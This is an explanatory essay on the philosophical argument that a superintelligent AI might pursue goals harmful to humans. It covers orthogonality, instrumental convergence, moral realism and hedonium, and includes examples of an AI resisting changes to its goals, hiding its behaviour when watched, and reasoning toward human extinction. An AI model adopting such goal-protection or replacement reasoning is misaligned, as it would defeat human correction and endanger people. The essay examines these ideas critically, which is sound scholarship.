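# Why an intelligence greater than ours might conflict with human goals: the arguments from its values and from its competence

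## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe reason from two claims about an agent much more intelligent than any human. Such an agent would not care most about what people care most about. And it would be very good at getting what it did care about, even with people trying to stop it. Philosophers and AI researchers have published versions of this reasoning since the early 2000s. In steps, it runs:

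1. The value premise: an agent much more intelligent than humans would not rank ordinary human pleasure, or human flourishing more widely, highest among the outcomes it could bring about.
2. The competence premise: such an agent would be very good at achieving its goals, even when humans oppose it.
3. The conflict step: its pursuit of those goals would damage what humans need or want.
4. The conclusion: if such an agent comes to exist, humans will probably lose much of what they need or want, possibly including their lives.

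The two premises do not yield the conclusion without the conflict step. An agent could want something very strange above all else, be superb at getting it, and still leave people alone because the thing it wanted took few resources to get or was far away. Short statements of the argument tend to leave this step out. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Nate Soares, a prominent defender of the argument, that its outline was minds without good values plus a great deal of power. Soares agreed that this was the gist, but he had just listed the conflict step as a separate question: "given that they want weird things, why would they kill us?"

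Some writers state a more severe version of the conclusion than others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes writers on both sides for switching between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk, and proposes reserving "existential risk" for human extinction. The conclusion above is broader, because it also covers a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters.

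### Intelligence, goals and rankings

"Intelligence" here means the ability to achieve goals. The AI researcher Shane Legg gave a well-known definition in his 2008 doctoral thesis, quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word similarly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Neither wisdom nor kindness is part of the definition. That a truly intelligent being would have to be good is a further claim, and it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the view that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

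A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. "Wants" here is shorthand for how a system selects its actions and doesn't imply that the system feels anything. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) illustrates the difference with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid bombs. It also has reasons to explore (there may be a shorter path to the pasture) and to pick up a gun, though nobody gave it the goal of surviving or owning weapons. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, including survival and acquiring resources.

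A ranking of outcomes is an agent's ordering of possible states of the world from most to least preferred. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they think of capable minds as having such rankings in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Systems that predict tomorrow's sky very well will give similar predictions, because there is only one sky, but systems that steer very well can head for different places, as generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, it says that an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility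 function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes can have high numbers.

The value premise concerns the outcome an agent ranks highest, but a goal-directed agent need not fixate on that outcome, as Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024) point out in a footnote to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. They use "goal-directed" to mean only that an agent has preferences between states of affairs and acts to make the higher-ranked ones more likely.

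To see why the footnote matters, suppose an agent gives a utility of 100 to a world devoted wholly to its own project, 90 to a world that it shares with flourishing humans, and 0 to a world in which humans have defeated it. Human flourishing is not ranked highest, but the agent may still choose to share. If it fights for the whole world and wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is 100*p*, while sharing gives it 90 for certain. So it fights only when *p* is above 0.9. If the utility of sharing were 20 instead, it would fight at any *p* above 0.2. We can therefore infer little from "not ranked highest" alone. The agent's choice also depends on how much less it values sharing than having the whole world, and on its odds of winning, which is where the competence premise enters.

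### What counts as a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had a similar definition and excluded two kinds of thing by it. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, since it was good at one game. Nor did corporations or the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can but are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and which in many fields do worse than individuals. (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

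Some definitions go further and include the competence premise. Tegmark equates intelligence with skill at achieving goals, and infers that a superintelligence must "by definition" be better than humans at achieving its goals, and so will prevail. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of their supplement, assume that neither individuals nor real groups of humans could compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain, and refer to a chapter of the book for their reasons. If "superintelligence" means something that beats humanity, it is an open question whether a system much smarter than people would be one. The competence premise as stated above still needs support, because it is about an agent defined only as much more intelligent than humans, not as one that would defeat them.

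### Why ordinary human pleasure

Pleasure is a natural starting point because almost everyone agrees that it is worth something, and philosophical hedonists think that nothing else is worth having for its own sake. If we could rely on a superintelligence to value one human good, pleasure might seem the best candidate. Published versions of the argument mostly refer to human goals, values or welfare instead. Bostrom makes a related point in 2012, when he warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share values that people associate with wisdom, including a taste for "the simple pleasures in life".

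"Ordinary human pleasure" here means the enjoyment that living humans get from lives they would recognise as their own. The qualifier "ordinary human" is needed because an agent could rank pleasure first and still have no use for people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It would want to fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. (The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman.) To save resources, the AI would run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out whatever the euphoria did not require, possibly including memory, language and perception of the outside world. It might also replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. The result could be an enormous amount of pleasure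 without anyone who would recognise the life as their own.

The premise widens to human flourishing for readers who think that friendship, knowledge or freedom also matter for their own sake. The argument needs this wider version. Many decent people do not put pleasure first, and a benevolent superintelligence might not either. It could care more about justice, or about people's freedom to run their own lives, and so fit the narrow premise while threatening nobody. The wider premise excludes such an agent, because the agent ranks human flourishing highest. The wider premise also covers a failure that Bostrom described in 2003, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to flourishing.

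Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a goal which favours humans would not be enough to make an AI treat them well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that cares about symmetry, and grant for the sake of argument that humans score very well on its odd notion of symmetry. Even so, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, and letting them live freely would not be the most efficient way to keep them. They compare this to the way farmers keep hens for eggs, in conditions chosen to save money. On this view, an agent treats people well only if it cares about them directly, at least a little. That is a weaker requirement than ranking them first, and it is consistent with the footnote on goal-directedness, under which people should want to know how much weight their lives carry in the whole ranking.

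### Why neither premise is enough alone

| | Weak competence | Strong competence |
|---|---|---|
| Values similar to human ones | Modest help, with mistakes that people can correct | Very large benefits |
| Values different from human ones | Local trouble, which people can contain | Catastrophe, if the conflict step also holds |

A highly competent machine that shared our goals would be a very good helper. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence with friendly goals could eliminate disease and poverty and offer people indefinitely long lives. Values that differ from ours are common, and Tegmark writes that human goals will win in the end as long as the machines are "relatively dumb". The only uncertainty, he says, is how much trouble the machines cause before people work out how to align them. A machine's competence also has to be broad to threaten human goals. The chess program Stockfish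 is far better at chess than any person and its play gives no weight to anyone's happiness, but it controls only its own chess moves, and the losing player can switch it off.

The word "similar" in the table is vague about whose values are meant. Bostrom worried in 2003 that the builders of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves. The usual word for the lower row is "misaligned", meaning that a system has goals that the people who built or use it would not endorse. A system that faithfully served a small clique would not be misaligned in this sense, but everyone else might still have reason to fear it.

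### How the argument took shape

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains most parts of the argument. He expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, perhaps unrivalled, and held that its motives need not resemble human ones. Its only goal could be to make paperclips, in which case it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In this version, the designers would be at fault for specifying the wrong top goal. Bostrom was fairly hopeful that they could specify the right one, and concluded that humanity would minimise its overall risk by building superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible".

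In 2012 he separated the general claims from the story and gave them their names, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, with credit to earlier work by Steve Omohundro on the "basic drives" of AI systems. *Superintelligence* (2014) joined to these the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the first superintelligence to shape the future as it likes. The conflict step is explicit by then: people are made of useful atoms and depend on many more resources, so an agent that gathers resources without limit could drive them extinct. Tegmark put the upshot in one line in 2017, that "the real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the board.)

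Yudkowsky and Soares changed the explanation of where the bad goals come from. They say developers grow AI systems by training and do not choose the result, so no designer has to write down a foolish goal. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* summarises three chapters of their 2025 book, which argue that greater intelligence goes together with systems that pursue their own ends, that those ends will be weird and at least slightly different from anything a human intended, and that these small differences will be enough for AIs to prefer a world without people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the conclusion. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, but say this book comes closest to a canonical case.

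Grace has done the most careful job of laying the argument out so that others can attack it. The AI Impacts statement of 2024 assumes that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody makes special efforts to reduce the risk. Three premises follow:

- At least some superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
- If so, the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
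- If most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems would either get what they want or at least take control away from humans.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives an earlier version, with "about as bad as an empty universe" where the later one has extinction. In both versions, her premise about preferred outcomes is much stronger than the value premise. It already contains the conflict step, since one of her reasons for it is that most goals give an agent incentives to seek power. Her premise about control corresponds to the competence premise. Her premise about goal-directedness states explicitly that there will be an agent with a ranking, which the four-step version assumes.

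AI Impacts judges that the argument "appears to be suggestive but not watertight". It gives each premise substantial probability, and so considers the conclusion too probable to neglect. In its view, whether the argument succeeds depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals are from human ones, and how much smarter it is. AI Impacts also doubts that the kind of goal-directedness that makes a system useful is the kind that makes it dangerous. Horses, for example, have aims of a sort, and are probably more useful to their owners than a horse that zealously optimised for something would be. AI Impacts also questions how much power intelligence alone brings, and objects that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which have not ended the world. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence partly meets this last objection, since a corporation is not a single intellect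 that outclasses people in nearly every field. The objection is still a problem for any version of the argument that relies on goals and power alone.

### Hatred, rebellion and consciousness

Films have attached ideas to the argument that are not part of it, the most familiar being that the AI would hate us. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats Yudkowsky's line, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", which goes on to say that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. Tegmark compares the AI to engineers who bear ants no grudge but flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

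Rebellion is a little closer to the argument. A rebel resents a master, but Bostrom thought in 2003 that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to revolt. His paperclip maker would still resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. From outside, that might be hard to tell from an uprising, but it would be resisting for the sake of making paperclips. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, finds that four speakers based their arguments on a hostile uprising and four on alien minds that need not be conscious or humanlike.

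Most writers on the subject set consciousness aside. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the driverless car that hits him has experiences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell when people were monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) disagrees, arguing that an AI that believed itself conscious might see itself as a utility monster. This is a philosopher's term for a being that gets so much more well-being out of resources than anyone else that maximizing total welfare would mean giving it everything. The AI could then conclude that killing all humans was morally right. This is a conjecture about what an AI would infer from a belief. The belief could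 be false, so the AI would not have to be conscious. The conjecture adds another way in which the value premise might come true, through an AI that was trying to be good.

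## Whether greater intelligence brings values that favour humans

Many people first respond to the value premise by saying that a highly intelligent agent would know better. We tend to think that cruelty involves a failure to understand something, and that people become more considerate as they learn more. If this is true of minds in general, a superintelligence would be kinder than any of us, and the argument for catastrophe fails at its first step. This reply requires that great intelligence brings good values, and that good values include a place for the humans now alive.

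### The orthogonality thesis

Doubts that intelligence improves values go back to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who learns that her glass contains petrol will put it down, but only because she already wanted not to poison herself. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including any facts about good and evil, and still want what it wanted before. The orthogonality thesis then follows fairly easily.

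Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but doesn't want to depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful system in which nothing works like a belief or a desire. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But by intelligence he means only skill at prediction and planning, and fully understanding those facts might require some other faculty.

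Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man will choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, and he does not do so because of any false belief. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but that the man could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, which is what we need to know to predict what he will do.

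Stuart Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

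Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI does about as well as any agent could, whatever the reward is for. No computer can run AIXI, so he next imagines giving an agent like it the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, such a machine is possible. He then argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that, for some goal, a human society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient system that pursues it, however badly the society wanted to. They also have to believe that the society itself could not pursue the goal efficiently, since a society is also a system that can have goals. This last consequence is very hard to accept, because people under a sufficiently terrible threat would get good even at making paperclips.

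The arguments so far concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about theoretical possibility, then use it to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That criticism is fair when applied to people who do this. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly useful as a warning to designers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. An optimist can accept that warning and still believe that very intelligent agents nearly always turn out decent.

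Evidence from humans that greater intelligence brings better values is thin. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that our machines may be more moral than we are, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) answer in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that whatever explains this in people, such as the way human brains and societies work, need not exist in a machine. Armstrong lists great scientists, who range from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and include a few, such as Shirō Ishii, who did evil things. A few examples can't refute a correlation, but they suggest that people near the top of the human range of intelligence can still have very bad values.

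### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. There the word means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, in which the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in both, and they can't find a single meaning that makes both premises true.

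If "intelligence" means general intelligence, some critics see no reason to believe in orthogonality. A person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing, and stop. A system that far outperforms humans in virtually every cognitive domain should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason to be afraid. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is far better at the game than any human and harms nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the board and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to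 win the war. They imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that can think of killing all humans to improve its chances, but apparently can't think that promises matter or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say it seems arbitrary to suppose that the program could recognise that its power supply is relevant but not that its goals need examining.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could think about all of this, including whether killing everyone would be bad. Its answer depends on what "bad" means. If the word means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, other things being equal, and a very intelligent system won't mistakenly believe that it is. If the word means "reduces the world's total of pleasure minus suffering", the system can agree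 that the killing is bad and still go ahead, because it was never trying to increase that total.

Reflection would seldom change an AI's goal either. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether it should care about ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for deciding is the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. He allows for some odd exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ if the maximiser switched to caring about ecosystems. The maximiser would then change its goal at once, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

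The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until something worthier came along. He later admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that sort.

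Häggström's reply explains the distinction between reasoning about means and reasoning about final goals, which Müller and Cannon consider arbitrary. A system trying to win at Go benefits from thinking about its power supply, but not from thinking about whether Go matters. The reply is weaker when a system has no settled final goal to protect, and humans may be like this. Häggström attributes our flexibility about goals to confusion about what we want. That is possible, though people who have changed their minds about what matters don't usually describe it that way.

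In their conclusion, Müller and Cannon also concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They deny only that it would be a general superintelligence. Defenders of the four-step argument can give up that term, because the argument requires only an agent that reliably gets what it wants against human opposition, whatever we call that ability.

### Learning what to want

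Even if a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, it might be difficult to produce one that hadn't learned some morality. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a hypothesis of this kind from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, with each kind of learning depending on the other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If AI systems learn in a similar way, it would be hard to remove their moral sensitivity without also damaging their intelligence. As Dung reads him, Railton doesn't rule out an immoral superintelligence but thinks we shouldn't expect one by default. Psychopaths are awkward evidence for this, though, because, as Dung mentions, they may understand morality quite well and not care about it.

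Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument, mostly from premises that he thinks Bostrom already accepts. He argues that nobody can program in a goal of any real complexity. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never be used because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. So the system will have to learn its goal. But it is puzzling how anything could learn a final goal, a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the system revises its goal to meet some further standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

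His way out is coherence. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warm cheer over cold cash, we think that he has changed his values and that he is the better for it. Petersen thinks that someone in this position adjusts goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision, and that a machine learning a complicated goal would have to do the same. A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its own future selves. Someone with Parfit's indifference to Tuesdays can't manage this. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knows that she will cancel in horror when the day comes, and so has to hire thugs to drag her there. (The thugs come from the philosopher Sharon Street.)

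Software can copy and split itself, so for a digital agent there is no clear line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that such an agent would also see no clear line between its own goals and those of its predecessors, who include its human designers and, through them, other people. The agent would try to make its goals cohere with everybody's, and he thinks ethical reasoning plausibly consists of doing just that. He puts the probability of his conclusion, that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, at about 30%. He also warns that the argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a precise shape and alloy.

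The step from successors to predecessors looks weakest. An agent has a reason to care whether its future selves will carry out its plans, because the plans will fail if they don't. It has no similar reason to carry out its predecessors' plans. Children often learn in detail what their parents wanted for them, and many choose something else. It is also doubtful that coherence is enough for ethics. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

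### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Dung thinks Railton, and Müller and Cannon, misconstrue the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns goals, and it leaves open how good a superintelligence would be at moral reasoning. Such a system might write the best ethics papers in the world, but if its only final goal was to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on them. Humans do seem to revise their final goals, and Dung suggests two reasons why an AI might differ. Perhaps the goals that people revise are not really final, since nobody reasons themselves out of wanting to breathe. Or perhaps reasoning helps shape human goals, while some other process sets those of an AI.

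To resist this, an optimist has to claim that knowing what is right is enough to motivate anyone to do it. Immanuel Kant and his followers are the best-known defenders of such views. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* summarises the dispute. Humeans think that desires are beyond rational criticism, while Kantians think that knowledge should change them and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. Among modern philosophers, Christine Korsgaard argues that an agent who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is already on the way to being ethical. Alan Gewirth held that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others.

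According to Häggström, three things would have to be true for an AI's greater intelligence to protect us. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and an agent that knows them must act on them (moral internalism). His name for the three together is the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that all three hold but can't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from AI without eliminating it.

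Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet it.

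For the sake of argument, Dung grants strong internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates. Strong internalists usually say that amoralists, who can explain morality very well but are completely unmoved by it, don't really judge that anything is wrong and only use the word as if in inverted commas. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't limit what someone can do without making one. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everybody to make paperclips, the strong internalist can say that it wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

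The same point answers a challenge from Müller and Cannon, who ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. It may not be, in which case the danger would come from a system that is enormously skilled at prediction and planning but lacks moral insight. To rule that out, an optimist would have to show that a system can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Dung thinks current training methods give some reason to doubt this, but he leaves the question open for abilities as broad as those of a superintelligence.

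Häggström suggests picturing an agent's final goal as a point that may move through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that there are a moderate number of resting places, in which case designers would need to start the system near a good one.

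Convergence might not help humans even if it happened. *What might superintelligences value?* imagines superintelligences that try to understand why the universe exists and discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which we are irrelevant. The article also suggests that trying to make an AI friendly could backfire. To be reliably friendly, an AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships, and an agent with that much understanding might be just the sort to give up its original values for the cosmic ones. This is very speculative, but the same problem comes up with pleasure, without any God or cosmic purpose.

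### Whose pleasure?

Even if the optimist is right on every point so far, and a superintelligence recognises that pleasure is good and suffering is bad and acts accordingly, it still has to decide whose pleasure to produce.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, exactly and for ever. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise pleasure, it will use all the resources it can get to fill the universe with hedonium, copies of the smallest possible mind that each repeat the most pleasurable experience possible.

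Even a machine told to maximise *human* pleasure could keep us alive but leave us little that we would recognise as our own lives. According to research cited by Muehlhauser and Helm, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The machine could therefore alter our brains so that we got the most pleasure from lying still on the ground. Asking it to satisfy human desires has a similar result. People's desires conflict, even within one person, so it would be easier to change what everybody wants than to provide it.

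An agent that sincerely believes that pleasure is the only good, and that it matters equally wherever it occurs, has no reason to prefer human pleasure. It could fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, without misunderstanding anything. The objection that a superintelligence would know nobody intended such an outcome therefore doesn't apply to hedonium, though it has some force against the example of the people on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of a universe full of hedonium that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

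An agent that gave priority to ending suffering could be worse for us still. Muehlhauser and Helm write that a machine whose final goal was to minimise human suffering would seemingly find a way to kill everyone painlessly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave a gentler version in a 2017 essay on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism". He imagined a fully benevolent superintelligence that understands human minds better than we do. It sees that nobody suffers from not existing, and that an evolved bias in favour of existence keeps us from seeing this. It concludes that it would be kindest if there were no more humans, even without digital minds to replace us. Metzinger presented this as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

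### Fifty million brains or fifty billion minds

Some invented figures show how badly humans could come out of a calculation about pleasure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose that someone can build a digital mind that feels exactly as much pleasure per hour as a happy human and needs only 0.02 watts. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, could then run either of these:

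- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50 million human brains
- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 0.02 = 50 billion digital minds

The digital minds would have a thousand times as much pleasure in total. This comparison understates the difference, because it leaves out the energy humans need for bodies, food and houses.

Now let *x* be the share of the power that goes to humans, and count the pleasure of one happy mind as one unit. The total is

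50 million × *x* + 50 billion × (1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is zero. The ratio of a thousand to one isn't essential here. If digital minds were only 1% more efficient, an agent that cared about nothing except the total would still give them every watt. To get a different result, it would have to weigh a human's pleasure more than a thousand times as heavily as a digital mind's, and then it would give every watt to the humans. An agent that maximises a simple sum of this kind doesn't share, except when the two uses are exactly equal.

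Nobody knows whether 0.02 watts is realistic, or whether a digital mind could feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that a suitably designed one could. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans out of the same resources, and think that with so many, at least one is likely to work. In their own illustration, the energy that supports one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds.

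Some of the nine ways concern only numbers and cost, since software is quick to copy and doesn't need a house. Others concern pleasure. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and tolerance because it evolved to make us reproduce, not to make us happy. It may also be fainter than human pain. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal matters as much, so natural selection would have favoured intense agony more than intense delight. Designers could create a digital mind without these limits. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a strange coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient, since much of our brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

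*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper seems to conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might be better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, or a great many minds might outweigh us collectively. The difference matters to people who dislike adding up benefits across individuals. They might be unmoved by fifty billion minds that are each as happy as an ordinary person, but still be moved by one mind that could suffer far more than any human can.

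### What could keep a place for people

Few moral philosophers are simple hedonists, and a superintelligence with good values need not be one either. It might value knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could outdo us in these too, with more and deeper friendships and elaborate projects that they never tire of, so these broader values help humans less than we might hope.

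Pluralism does help if the agent wants some of each kind of thing and cares less about each additional bit. Suppose that it wants a world with both humans and digital minds, and chooses *x* to maximise

*a* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × ln(1 − *x*),

where *a* is the weight that it gives to humans and ln is the natural logarithm. The best choice is then *x* = *a*. With a weight of only 1%, humans keep 10 megawatts, enough for half a million brains in the example. People could do fairly well under an agent like this without being anywhere near the top of its ranking. But somebody would have to explain why a superintelligence would have values of this shape, and why humans would be one of the things it wanted some of.

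Rights offer firmer protection. If killing people or taking their property is wrong however much good it does, an agent that respects rights can't replace us by force. Shulman and Bostrom worry that humans could lose out even if no one violates their rights, through principles that liberal societies already accept. If everyone is entitled to an equal basic income, including digital minds that can multiply very fast, the payment would soon have to fall below what a human needs to live. If everyone has a vote, the fifty billion minds in the example, which would need only one power station, would leave eight billion humans with about 14% of the electorate. The obvious remedy is to restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be fair, since we would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste.

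Another possibility is that we have special duties to people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, we have no duty to create digital minds, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Taken strictly, the view also gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people cannot accept. And its special protection for humans ends once digital minds exist, because they are then existing people too.

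Special duties could also count against humans when the agent is an AI. Humans may be entitled to favour their own species, somewhat as parents favour their own children. But if such reasons depend on who the agent is, a superintelligence would presumably have reasons to favour its own kind. Shulman and Bostrom consider a principle that favours members of our own communities over strangers, but they note that it would also favour any AI systems we worked with, possibly over humans on the other side of the world.

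An agent that was unsure which moral theory was right might hedge, but whether this would help us depends on how it hedged. One method is to multiply what is at stake under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. In the example, an agent using this method would give everything to the digital minds as soon as it thought there was more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that their pleasure counted as much as ours. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, and suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian who wanted everything for the digital minds would lose almost nothing, and humans might get 90% or more of what they could want, because the economy would be so large.

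The compromise, which gives humans 0.01% of the energy, is generous to them only in a civilisation that draws much of its energy from space. In the example, 0.01% of a gigawatt is enough for only 5,000 brains. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts, and for that to be 0.01% of the total, the total would have to be about 200,000 terawatts, somewhat more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Someone would also have to make the digital minds keep to the bargain once they vastly outnumbered us. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating them so that most want to uphold it, which again depends on giving AI the right goals.

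### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some people think that it would be no loss if happier minds replaced us, or at least that we could not rightly complain. Shulman and Bostrom describe, but do not recommend, a simple utilitarian view on which, once such minds exist, we ought to hand over everything to them and let humanity die out if we are no longer useful. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't want to advocate it. Dung grants in a footnote that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist a superintelligence that brought it about. Moral realists in particular will find this reasoning hard to escape, because if an outcome really is best, all things considered, it seems like special pleading to object that it is bad for us.

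Critics reply that humans may give their own kind some preference. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that we have moral reason, at least relative to our being human, to oppose creating beings whose claims would dominate ours. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this sort of argument because people have used similar ones to justify oppressing other races and abusing animals. Still, opposition to replacement isn't always selfish, since many people would also be sorry to see hedonium replace whales. And if the digital minds felt nothing, replacement would destroy all the pleasure in the world for no gain, and no one would be left to notice the mistake.

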